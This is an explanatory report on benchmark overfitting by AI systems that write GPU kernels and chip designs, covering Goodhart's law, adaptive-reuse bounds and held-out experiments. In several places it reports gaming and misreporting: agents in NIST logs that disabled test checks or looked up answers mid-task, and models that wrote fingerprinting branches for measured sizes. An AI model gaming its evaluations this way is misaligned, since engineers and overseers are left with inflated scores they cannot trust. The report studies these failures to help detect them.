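# Benchmark overfitting in AI-assisted engineering: high scores that do not carry over to real design goals

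## What it means to overfit an engineering benchmark

Benchmark overfitting is a gain in a test score that does not carry over to the tasks the test is meant to represent. The problem is older than artificial intelligence, but it matters more now that AI systems write software, program graphics processors and lay out chips. These systems often produce many candidates and keep the one that scores best.

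In an invented example of overfitting, an engineer asks an AI system to speed up a program that multiplies square matrices. A script times each candidate on matrices of size 256 and 512, and the system keeps the fastest. The winning program checks the matrix size and, for 256 and 512, runs code written for exactly those sizes, which is 3 times as fast as the old program. Every other size goes to a general routine that the script never times, and on size 384 that routine runs at 0.8 times the old speed. All the answers are correct and the script reports a threefold speedup, but an engineer whose matrices have size 384 now has a slower program.

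The script and its two sizes form a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with an automatic rule that turns a solution into a score. The *design goal* is what the engineer wants from the finished product, which here is fast multiplication at whatever sizes the work requires. The benchmark measures only part of that goal. Speed at 256 and 512 is a *proxy*, a quantity that is easy to measure and that the search optimises in place of the goal. Size 384 can serve as a *held-out test*, a task or setting that plays no part in the optimisation and is scored afterwards. A gain *transfers* if it also appears on the held-out test or in real use.

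With these terms the amount of overfitting is a subtraction:

overfitting = gain on the benchmark − gain in intended use

The gain is the new speed divided by the old speed, minus one, so an unchanged program has a gain of zero. The benchmark gain is 3 − 1 = 2. At size 384 the gain is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. For an engineer who uses only size 384, the overfitting is 2 − (−0.2) = 2.2, which is more than the benchmark gain.

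The second term depends on who uses the program and for what. Suppose the old program spent an hour on each of the three sizes. The new one needs 20 minutes, 20 minutes and 75 minutes, for a total of 115 minutes instead of 180. The real gain is then 0.57, and the overfitting falls to 1.43. The new program is a net loss only when size 384 took more than about 73% of the old running time. For someone who multiplies only matrices of size 256 and 512, the overfitting is zero. The code is the same in all of these cases, so nobody can determine the amount of overfitting from the code alone.

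In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), language models rewrote GPU programs over repeated rounds. One winning program had a fast path for a size measured in the benchmark. It ran 2.95 times as fast as the original in the benchmark, but only 0.23 times as fast on a held-out size.

### From specification to chip, and from issue to patch

Two kinds of engineering supply most of the evidence on this subject, and they differ in how far the score stands from the product.

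A digital chip begins as a specification, which states what the circuit must do and within what limits. Engineers turn the specification into *RTL*, a description of the circuit's registers (small stores that hold values from one clock tick to the next) and the logic between them, written in a language such as Verilog. In simulation, a computer runs the RTL against a testbench, which supplies inputs and checks the outputs. Synthesis then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections. Placement gives each gate and each larger block, such as a memory, a position on the silicon, and routing lays the wires. A final set of checks, called signoff, comes before manufacture. Engineers judge the result by its power, performance and area (*PPA*), meaning how much electricity the chip draws, how fast it runs and how much silicon it takes up.

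PPA determines whether a chip can compete, but it emerges late in this sequence, in stages that require heavy computation. *LLMs in Digital EDA* (Youngman, Sestito and Prodromakis, 2026), a survey of language models in electronic design automation, the software that carries out these steps, notes that small changes in the RTL can also have large and unpredictable effects on PPA. Most benchmarks for AI-written RTL therefore stop at simulation. They report a pass rate, the share of tasks on which a generated solution passes the tests, often as pass@1, which allows one attempt per task.

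A design can pass simulation and still be incorrect or inefficient. Youngman and colleagues cite a result in which 44.2% of the designs that had passed their testbench failed formal equivalence checking, a mathematical comparison that covers every possible input, whereas a testbench covers only a sample. They also cite functionally correct designs that took up 1.11 to 1.38 times the area of designs optimised by people. Some timing errors in Verilog don't show up in simulation and appear only in the fabricated chip, where correcting them requires a new production run that costs millions of dollars and causes months of delay. These problems can arise without anyone tuning a design to the testbench, so they are not in themselves overfitting, but they suggest how far a system that does tune to it could raise its score without producing a better design.

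Software has a shorter path, which starts with an issue (a written report of a bug or missing feature) or a specification. A programmer then writes a new program or a patch, which is a set of changes to existing code. Increasingly, the programmer is an *agent*, a language model that uses tools and works in repeated steps towards a task. Automated tests then run the code and compare its outputs with the expected outputs. A benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, a popular collection of bugs from real projects, ends with these tests. In a working team, a colleague also reviews the patch, and other people have to maintain it for years.

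When the goal is speed, the benchmark also measures running time. Many of the experiments on AI-written code concern *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). The benchmark usually checks that a kernel's output matches that of a trusted reference program within a small numerical tolerance, then divides the reference program's running time by the kernel's. Measuring speed is easier here than in chip design because the code that passes the test is the code that ships, whereas RTL that passes simulation must still go through synthesis, placement and routing before its speed can be determined.

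### Four routes to an empty score

*Selection on a proxy* can produce a high score that does not reflect the design goal, even when none of the candidates uses a trick. If a hundred programs are equally good in real use but differ by chance in how well they suit the benchmark, the top scorer will be the one that suits it best, and its score will include that luck. A program can also fit the benchmark through a sensible-looking choice of method. In one of Gallego's cryptographic tasks, a model chose a way of sorting numbers into buckets that works well when the numbers are evenly spread, as they were in the benchmark. The program's code contained no check for the benchmark's data, yet it ran 6.87 times as fast as the original on the benchmark and 1.02 times as fast on unevenly spread numbers.

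*Contamination* is the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. It can easily happen because many benchmarks are public and developers collect training text from the public web. A model that has memorised an answer gets the same score as one that has worked it out, but its score measures recall and gives little information about how it will perform on new tasks whose answers have not been published.

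In *fingerprinting*, the method used by the matrix program, code recognises the settings that the benchmark measures and changes its behaviour accordingly. This requires no special access. A matrix program receives the size as an ordinary input, and the programs in Gallego's two sets of tasks also received their settings at run time. The models were not instructed to game the test, and one task specification even forbade them to write the benchmark's values into the program as fixed constants. The winning program on that task complied with the wording by reading the value from its input, then branched on it.

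Fingerprinting can also defeat a held-out test if the model can see the held-out setting. Three of the task descriptions in the same study disclosed that setting by mistake, and for each of the three tasks, at least one model wrote a dedicated branch for it. Those programs passed the held-out test with large gains, but the test was then measuring whether the model could copy a detail from its instructions.

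A *scoring exploit* raises the score without solving the task, by manipulating the scorer or timer or by using leaked answers. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* gives examples from the logs of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. Some agents disabled checks inside a test to make it pass. Others looked up a newer version of the code they were supposed to repair. The center classifies these lookups as "solution contamination" because the agent found the answer during the test. In this report, contamination means only that answers were in the training data, so looking up an answer mid-task counts as a scoring exploit. The distinction matters because cutting off internet access during the test prevents lookups but does not affect what a model has already memorised.

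NIST's *Background* to the same work argues that a solution that subverts the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement, whether or not the model understood what it was doing. That seems right for all four routes. Selection on a proxy is the clearest case, because the search alone can produce an inflated score even when nothing is wrong with any individual candidate.

### One solution or the whole model

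"Overfitting" can describe either a solution or a model, and a test for one can miss the other. A *solution*, such as a program, circuit or layout, overfits when it suits the benchmark's settings but does badly elsewhere. Running the same solution under new settings tests for this. A *model* overfits when its training, or its developers' repeated choices among versions, have raised its score on the benchmark's tasks without raising its ability on other tasks of the same kind. Testing for this requires giving the model new tasks.

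A solution can overfit a benchmark without the model overfitting it, and the reverse is also possible. In Gallego's experiments the models' weights stayed frozen, so the search could fit only the programs to the benchmark. The same model, asked for a general matrix routine and given no score to improve, might have written a perfectly good one. If a model has memorised a published fix for a bug, that fix may be excellent and work in every setting, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model can repair bugs whose fixes nobody has published.

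Training can also make a model overfit a benchmark without memorising any answers. Youngman and colleagues describe circuit-writing models that are rewarded when their code compiles, passes tests and meets targets for power, performance and area (PPA), all measured against fixed reference designs. According to their survey, this training improves performance on isolated tasks but generalises poorly beyond them. This is the survey's judgement rather than the result of a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how large the risk is.

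### Lower scores with other causes

Overfitting is only one possible reason for a score to drop on a new test. Another is a *flawed test*, which rejects correct solutions or accepts wrong ones. Computers round numbers as they add them, so two correct programs that add a long list in different orders can give slightly different totals. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that a tolerance of one part in ten thousand was too strict for AI-written kernels for this reason. Under that tolerance, the share of single-operation tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. An engineer who saw only the two percentages might mistake the drop for a loss of skill.

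Errors in the other direction are harder to classify. One kernel in the same study had to average a quantity over a very large table, and it matched labels to rows instead of columns. It passed the test because random data give almost the same average either way. Zhang and colleagues list it among the hacks, but an ordinary indexing mistake would produce the same code, and the fault would then lie entirely with a test too weak to catch it.

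A slow baseline has a similar effect on speed scores. If the baseline program runs with a standard acceleration switched off, every new program that switches it on looks fast, even if it was not fitted to the benchmark.

The new task may also simply be harder. The best-known demonstration comes from image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the first and by 11 to 14 on the second. Researchers had tuned their models against the old images for most of a decade, which made overfitting the natural suspect. To examine it, the study split the difference in error between the old test and the new one into three parts:

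error on old test − error on new test = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalisation gap

The adaptivity gap is the model's error on the old test minus the error it would make on an unlimited supply of images of the old kind. Tuning to the test widens this gap, which corresponds to overfitting. The distribution gap is the difference between the model's errors on unlimited supplies of old-kind and new-kind images, which reflects a change in difficulty. The generalisation gap is the sampling error from using a finite new test.

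Nobody can separate the first two parts for a single model, so the study compared many. If tuning had caused the drop, later models should have lost more accuracy, because they had more years of tuning behind them, but they lost less. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their new ImageNet images, the models' accuracies almost exactly matched the original ones. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that tuning was an unlikely cause of the drop.

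That reassurance does not transfer directly to engineering, because the image benchmarks had thousands of test items and people did the tuning slowly. An automatic search that repeatedly receives detailed timings on two or three settings has far more opportunity to fit them. The same method still applies, in that a drop needs a comparison before it counts as evidence of overfitting, either across several models or with the old program on the same new task. This is why the matrix example divides by the old program's speed at size 384, which removes any slowdown that affects every program at that size.

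Even the ratio can miss a real improvement if the hardware has reached its limit in the new setting. In one of Gallego's simulation tasks, a gain of 1.26 times fell to 1.00 on a held-out size where the old and new programs both ran at 97% of that limit. He classes such cases as benign, separate from programs that overfit the benchmark.

### Legitimate specialisation

Engineers tune things to particular uses all the time. A team that lays out the blocks of one chip needs a layout that suits that chip, and it makes no difference that the same arrangement would be useless for another. Tuning to the one design that the team will build is no fault, even when an algorithm does it by trial and error and the result transfers to nothing else. (Whether the trial-and-error score agrees with the quality of the finished chip is a separate matter, and there a proxy can still mislead.)

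Zhang and colleagues accept kernels specialized to the shape of the data, but not kernels that exploit the particular values in the test data. They defend a kernel that handles exactly 64 channels, because a fixed count lets the compiler unroll the loop and keep every intermediate value in the processor's fastest storage. The kernel is correct for its intended use and ran 2.2 times as fast as the standard library. They reject a kernel that should replace negative numbers with zero but returns its input unchanged at the benchmark's exact size. This relies on the test data containing no negative numbers, so the kernel gives wrong answers on other valid inputs. When two language models audited the surviving fast kernels, both flagged the 64-channel kernel as a hack, and the researchers had to overrule them.

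Gallego treats branches on size as signs of overfitting because his task specifications explicitly required programs that work for general settings, whereas the KernelBench tasks fix the shape and give it to the model. He does not object to all branches. One model wrote separate code for each of three announced settings, tuned all of them equally well, and kept its gain on the held-out one. The problem arises when a program singles out the measured cases and neglects the rest. How much performance it loses on the rest has to be measured. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that kernels tuned on one input shape lost speed on others for two simple operations but kept it for a more complex block of a neural network.

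The computer industry was arguing about the line between legitimate and benchmark-specific optimisation before language models wrote any code. SPEC, a consortium that publishes processor benchmarks, requires that an optimisation help "a class of programs larger than" its own test suites, though it acknowledges that an exact line is sometimes hard to draw (SPEC, 2020). In early 2024 SPEC applied this rule to an Intel compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions. According to the SPEC notice reproduced in ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024), the compiler used prior knowledge of one benchmark's code and data to make an optimisation with narrow applicability. SPEC attached the notice to more than 2,600 published results, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*, and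 stopped publishing new results that relied on the optimisation. The effect on overall scores was probably small, because only one test in each suite had benefited, according to ServeTheHome.

SPEC's criterion fits its purpose because buyers use its scores to predict how a processor will run their own programs. But applying the same criterion to a kernel for a single product with a single matrix size would mean rejecting good engineering. A benchmark's publisher can settle most such disputes in advance by stating which uses the score is meant to represent. Without that statement, the second term of the subtraction is undefined.

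## Theory: why repeated scoring inflates scores

### Selection from noise

Suppose an AI system writes 100 programs that all run at the same speed, and a script times each one once. Timings vary a little from run to run, for instance because other processes are using the machine. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, most timings will be within 1% of the true value, but the program with the fastest timing will on average look about 2.5% faster than it is. If the system selects that program and reports its timing, it will on average overstate the program's speed by about 2.5%, even though no program is faster than the others.

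Timing the winner again removes the false gain. The system chose this program because its first error was favourable, but that choice does not affect the second error, which is as likely to hurt as to help. On average, the new timing shows no gain.

The false gain grows slowly with the number of candidate programs. It is about 1.5% for 10 programs, 3.2% for 1,000 and 3.9% for 10,000. It is also proportional to the noise, so averaging 100 runs of each program cuts it by a factor of ten.

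Real candidates differ in quality as well as luck. If the true speeds also have a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 100 will look about 3.5% faster than average, and on average half of that lead is real. Picking the top scorer is still the best choice available, even though its score overstates its true speed on average.

Repeated timing doesn't correct for luck in the choice of tasks. If a program happens to suit matrices of size 256 and 512, it will do just as well on them in the next run, and only testing new sizes can show that it was lucky. Most of the theory below concerns this kind of luck, which is the difference between a program's average on the benchmark's tasks and its average over all the tasks that matter to the engineer.

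### Goodhart effects in engineering

Selection from noise is one case of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship to the goal. The engineering examples below are invented.

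The effect just described is called *regressional* Goodhart. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so a search for high proxy values also finds high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. They can both be right, because an engineer who knows the size of the noise can halve the winner's 3.5% lead to get an estimate that isn't inflated, but still can't tell which of the 100 programs is the fastest.

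*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the search reaches values at which the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary chip layouts, shorter total wiring may go with a faster chip. A program that minimises wire length could pack the blocks so tightly that the router runs out of room and must send wires on long detours. Measuring instruments can also fail at extremes, as when a coarse timer reads zero for any run shorter than a microsecond. According to *Embedded Agency*, this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

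In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention changes the link between score and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Similarly, an agent can raise its score on a speed benchmark by editing the timer, without making anything run faster. Milder interventions can bring real improvements and still make the score a weaker measure. If a developer trains a model until its Verilog always compiles, its designs improve, but the pass rate can no longer separate models by how often their code compiles.

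*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A supplier whose sales depend on a benchmark has a similar incentive to tune its product to the test. An AI system that searches for fast programs can produce programs tuned to the test without any such party, because the search keeps whatever scores well.

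How much harm further optimisation does depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. In the example with bell-curve noise and programs of varying quality, a longer search still finds better programs on average. Suppose instead that one candidate in 1,000 triggers a timer bug that shows a hundredfold speedup. A search over 100 candidates has a 10% chance of including one, and a search over 5,000 has a 99% chance, so the longer search almost always ends with a program whose score is unrelated to its speed.

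### Learning from earlier scores

So far the system has written all its programs before seeing any score. Under that condition a large test set can support a huge number of comparisons. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, applied to k candidates and n independent test items, gives

chance that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 test items and 1,000 candidates, all the scores are within 2.3 percentage points of their true values with 95% confidence. A million candidates would widen the margin only to 3.0 points.

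The guarantee fails if the system reads each score before it writes the next candidate, because later candidates then depend on the test items. Statisticians call this *adaptive* reuse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger on artificial data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random attributes for each example and assigned the labels by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a vote. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets. Each chosen attribute had matched the holdout labels slightly better than chance, and the vote combined these 500 chance matches.

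Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst submits a candidate, and the program compares its training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise the program returns the holdout score with random noise added, and charges the analyst's budget for overfitting. In the coin-toss experiment this prevented the false result, and when the researchers made 20 attributes truly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier. (The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.)

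Public leaderboards have the same problem. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, gives participants the test questions, keeps the answers, and scores each submission on a public part of the test set. It uses a private part for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on such a leaderboard that requires no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
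2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the majority answer among the lists that remain.

With 4,000 public answers, a random list scores 50%, give or take about 0.8 points. By a rough calculation, the majority list scores about 61% on these answers after 1,000 submissions. It still scores 50% on the private answers, because its author has learned nothing about the questions. In general, the false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public answers. This is much faster than the growth with fixed candidates.

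Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. This hides small chance gains, so participants cannot accumulate them, and the worst-case error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions. The drawback is that participants learn little about failed attempts. The Ladder also depends on each participant using one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items sufficient for a given accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one person holds. An AI system that runs many searches in parallel and pools their scores would presumably weaken the protection in the same way.

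### A bound for automatic program search

Gallego applies this theory to searches in which a language model proposes programs and a benchmark scores them. His model has four quantities. N is the number of test instances, each consisting of a setting (such as a matrix size) and its input data. B is the range of possible scores on one instance. The number of bits of feedback that the search receives is k, where one bit is a single yes-or-no answer, such as whether the new program beat the old one. The last quantity, β, is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. He proves that, with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's true score is more than r below its measured score, where

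r = B · √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

The proof reduces the adaptive search to a fixed list of candidate programs. After k yes-or-no answers, a search can have at most 2ᵏ different histories, and its next program depends only on its history and on random choices independent of the test. The list of all programs it could submit, at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ of them, is therefore fixed before anyone draws the test instances. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each program on the list, and adding up the failure probabilities gives r.

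For a search with ten rounds, one bit of feedback per round, three test instances and β = 0.05, the margin of error is B√((11 × 0.693 + 3.00) / 6) = 1.33B. This is larger than the whole range of scores, so the benchmark result provides no guarantee. Reducing the margin to 0.1B takes about 530 instances. Gallego's software returned three full-precision speeds per round, which he counts as 1,920 bits over ten rounds. With that much feedback, the margin of error is 14.9B, and reducing it to 0.1B takes about 67,000 instances.

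Feedback explains only part of this. Without feedback (k = 0), three instances still give a margin of 0.78B, and reducing it to 0.1B takes about 184. Three settings are therefore too few to certify general performance, even for a program that nobody has tuned to them. A single held-out setting is also too few. It can expose a program that fails there, but one success is weak evidence of how the program will perform in untested settings.

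An r above B doesn't mean that scores are inflated by that amount either. The formula describes the worst possible search, and real searches may not inflate scores at all. It also assumes randomly drawn test instances, whereas Gallego's benchmarks use a fixed set of three settings per task, which makes overfitting even easier.

### An attack that reaches the bound

Gallego also proves a lower bound by constructing a search that inflates its score at the rate the formula allows, up to a constant factor. The construction assumes that a program can detect which group a test instance belongs to and run faster or slower accordingly, an assumption he calls *richness*.

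Suppose matrix sizes fall into 12 groups that are equally common in real use, and a benchmark draws 48 sizes at random. By chance, some groups will appear more often than others. The search uses the benchmark to test whether a program that is fast on group 1 and slow on group 2 beats a plain program. If it does, group 1 appears in the benchmark at least as often as group 2. Five more tests compare the other five pairs. The search then writes a program that is fast on whichever group in each pair is more common in the benchmark and slow on the other.

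In real use the fast and slow groups cancel exactly, so this program is no better than the plain one, but it scores higher on the benchmark. Gallego's theorem guarantees an average inflation of at least 3 points on a 100-point scale in this example, and his simulations gave about 14, using only six yes-or-no answers. Limiting feedback to one bit per round doesn't prevent the attack, because the attack needs only one bit per round.

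Richness is hard to avoid in programs that receive their settings as input, because one line of code that compares the matrix size with 256 is enough to create it.

The attack fails if the program can't guess which settings to name. Gallego considers programs that treat at most L specific settings differently from the rest, on a test where no single setting has a probability above μ. If this special treatment changes the score on an instance by at most σ, the average inflation is at most 2σL√(μ/N). When a billion settings are equally likely, a program that names only a few can therefore inflate its score very little.

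He compares two ways to test an arithmetic routine from Kyber, an encryption scheme. The routine works with remainders after division by a fixed number, and published standards use only a few such numbers, including 3329, 8380417 and 12289. A model that knows the standards can write a branch for each, so holding one back gives very little protection. The other test draws the problem size from about 100,000 values that avoid the usual powers of two. In an example with 2,048 test instances and 128 named settings, this limits score inflation to 0.018σ. When the values can be guessed, an attack at the same scale is guaranteed to inflate scores by at least 0.031σ on average, and simulations gave 0.14σ.

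Unguessable sizes protect only against programs that name individual sizes. A program can also divide sizes into ranges and favour the ranges that appear more often in the benchmark. In one of Gallego's simulations, that strategy produced more than 40 times as much inflation as naming individual sizes. Unguessable sizes also don't protect against a method that suits the statistical pattern of the test data, such as the bucket-sorting program that needed evenly spread numbers. Catching that kind of program requires test data with a different pattern.

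### Reused test sets that held up

Evidence from image recognition and Kaggle indicates that scores on the most heavily used machine learning benchmarks mostly aren't badly inflated, although they would be if worst-case theory described ordinary practice.

Recht and colleagues concluded that years of tuning on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were an unlikely cause of the lower accuracy on their new images. They had expected CIFAR-10 to suffer more from tuning, because it is small enough for many researchers to experiment on easily, but they found no more adaptive overfitting there than on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model lost only 2.9 points, while the weakest model they highlight lost 12.5. For comparison, Gallego's formula gives a worst-case margin of about 19 points for a test of 10,000 images and a search with 1,000 yes-or-no answers.

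*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants saw their public scores throughout a competition but learned their private scores only at the end, so a public score well above the private one suggests overfitting. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores were generally close, and among the top tenth of submissions they typically differed by less than one percentage point.

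One of these competitions, on speech recognition, drew 24,263 submissions against 3,171 public test items. Its worst-case margin would be larger than the entire scale if the submissions were treated as a single search with one bit per submission. But among the top tenth of submissions, private scores tended to be slightly higher than public ones. The exceptions among the other competitions had unusual test sets. One had 90 public items, another took all its data from seven people, and in a third the public and private parts were not comparable samples.

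The Kaggle result doesn't rule out adaptive overfitting. In most of the competitions that Roelofs and colleagues examined closely, large gaps were more common than chance alone would produce, especially among top submissions. They caution that their model of chance was idealised and that very large test sets make even trivial gaps statistically significant. The evidence on automatic tuning is somewhat more worrying. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a study of programs that search for good training settings, observed overfitting from the search in about 40% of runs.

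Researchers have proposed several reasons for the mild results. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that competing models tend to make similar predictions, so a thousand models provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances to get lucky. It adds that researchers usually publish only when they clearly beat the previous best. Similarly, Blum and Hardt note that people who use the test set only to check for a clear improvement are in effect running the Ladder by hand. These explanations don't guarantee that the next benchmark will be safe, because a different kind of search may not produce models with such similar predictions or count only clear improvements.

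### When the candidate is a program

An AI system that optimises programs lacks most of these protections. Gallego's search had only three settings to fit, each timed separately. It accepted any improvement, however small, whereas a researcher would need a result worth publishing.

A program can also overfit a benchmark more easily than an image classifier can. The classifier learns from separate training data, and its developers normally see only its overall test accuracy. To gain ten percentage points on a test of 10,000 images through luck alone, it would need to get 1,000 extra images right for reasons that don't apply to other images. A program can cover a benchmark with three settings using only three fingerprinting branches, each of which recognizes one setting.

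For the same reason, a rule like the Ladder would help little here. It hides small improvements that might be luck, but the gain from a branch that triples the measured speed would exceed any reasonable margin. The speed at the tested size is real, and repeating the measurement would confirm it.

Repeated scoring does not make overfitting inevitable. A model may write a general program because that is the easiest way to score well. In Gallego's experiments, 37 of 53 benchmark gains carried over to a held-out setting. The theory explains why benchmark scores alone are not enough to tell those 37 gains from the other 16.

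### Rankings and training on the test task

Moritz Hardt, a co-author of both the Ladder paper and the Kaggle study, now holds that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but can be repaired, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". In the abstract of his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), he acknowledges many reasons why results transfer poorly from benchmarks to the real world. According to Agenda Bookshop's description of the book, he sees the ranking of models as the main scientific product of benchmarks and the evaluation of any single model as less important.

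The ImageNet replication fits this view. The models' accuracy dropped but they kept their order, so a team that had picked its model from the old ranking would still have chosen well.

With language models, even the ranking may be unreliable. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines how developers use knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. A developer might add thousands of practice problems in the benchmark's style without including any of its actual questions. This isn't contamination, and the paper doesn't treat it as misconduct, but one model can outrank another because it has had more practice. The paper proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them.

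That remedy applies to comparisons between models. It can't correct the score of a single program that an AI system has tuned to a benchmark. Ranking such programs may be no more reliable than scoring them, since the order of two programs can reverse at a size the benchmark leaves out.

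## Held-out tests of AI-written GPU kernels and processor components

A held-out test run after the search ends is the most direct way to find out whether a benchmark gain transfers. Gallego ran such tests on enough GPU kernels to estimate a failure rate, then examined the code behind every failure.

### A search with one setting held back

The experiment has 22 tasks in two suites. Metal-Sci contains 10 tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating fluids, magnets or bodies that attract each other by gravity. Metal-ZK contains 12 from cryptography, many of them steps in zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The models write every kernel in Metal, Apple's GPU programming language. According to Gallego, training data contain almost no Metal code for these tasks, so the gains are unlikely to come from memorised solutions.

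Each run pairs one task with one of three models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A run starts from a working kernel and lasts 10 to 15 rounds. In each round the model receives the best kernel so far and the results of its previous attempt, and writes a new kernel. The software then checks the new kernel's answers and times the kernel in three settings. For each setting, the software divides the kernel's speed by the highest speed the hardware could sustain on that task. The score is the geometric mean of the three fractions, or zero if any answer is wrong. The new kernel replaces the current best only if it scores higher.

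After the last round, the software tests the surviving kernel once in a fourth setting. In some tasks, only the problem size changes. Others use a different variant of an encryption scheme, a different prime number for the arithmetic, or unevenly distributed data. The models never receive results from this setting.

Gallego counts a *win* when the final kernel is at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel on the benchmark. The win transfers if the kernel is also correct and at least 1.05 times as fast in the held-out setting. For most of the kernels he timed repeatedly, the score varied by less than 1% between repetitions, so the 5% threshold is well above this variation. The exception was a number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, whose score varied by up to about 10%.

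### Sixteen gains that did not transfer

The 65 completed runs produced 53 wins, of which 37 (70%) transferred to the held-out settings and 16 (30%) did not. The failure rate was similar in the two suites, where 9 of 32 wins failed to transfer in Metal-ZK and 7 of 21 in Metal-Sci. A 95% confidence interval for the overall failure rate is about 20% to 44%, treating the wins as independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the three models worked on the same tasks and faced the same held-out settings.

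Some large gains carried over even under demanding changes of setting. In one task, multiplying points on an elliptic curve, Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel that ran 2.70 times as fast as the original on the benchmark's curve and 2.71 times as fast on a different one. The kernel reads the curve's parameters from its input and uses them throughout its calculations, with no special case for the benchmark's curve.

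To find out why the other 16 failed, Gallego had a language model, Claude Fable 5, inspect each run's code, prompts and measurements. The model followed a fixed list of definitions and had to cite specific code or a measurement for each verdict. Gallego reviewed the results.

| Cause of failure | Wins | Example | Benchmark speedup | Held-out speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned for the measured settings and neglected for others | 9 | Magnet simulation, GPT-5.5 | 1.09 | 0.88 |
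| Wrong answers in code that the search never ran | 2 | Statistical sampling, Opus 4.7 | 10.6 | Wrong answer |
| Method suited to the measured data or sizes | 3 | Sorting curve points into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| Harmless, because the hardware had reached its limit | 2 | Number-theoretic transform, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.40 | 1.01 |

Most of the nine kernels in the top row contain a branch. In the magnet simulation, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for grids of width 256, 1,024 and 2,048, the three sizes in the benchmark. The held-out grid has a width of 1,536, so it falls through to untuned code.

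In the held-out setting, seven of the nine kernels lost their advertised gain and ran at 0.88 to 1.01 times the original speed. The Fourier transform kernel described earlier and a multiplication kernel were much slower, at 0.23 and 0.34 times the original speed.

The two kernels that gave wrong answers could do more damage. The one for statistical sampling has versions for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and uses the 32-dimension version for everything else, so it gives wrong answers when the problem has 24. The other is for a cryptographic lookup task. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote separate arithmetic for two prime numbers, and its code for the second prime contains a constant of about 9 billion that is too large by 5. The benchmark used only the first prime, so this code never ran during the search. The kernel won with a speedup of 36.5 and then failed the held-out test. Neither error raised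 the benchmark score, but the search had no way to detect them.

In the third row, one of Opus 4.7's kernels shows how an average can hide a loss even within the benchmark. Its version of the magnet simulation ran at about 0.96 times the original speed on both of the larger grids. It still won because its gain on the smallest grid raised the geometric mean enough to compensate. On the held-out grid, which lies between the two larger ones in size, it ran at 0.94 times the original speed.

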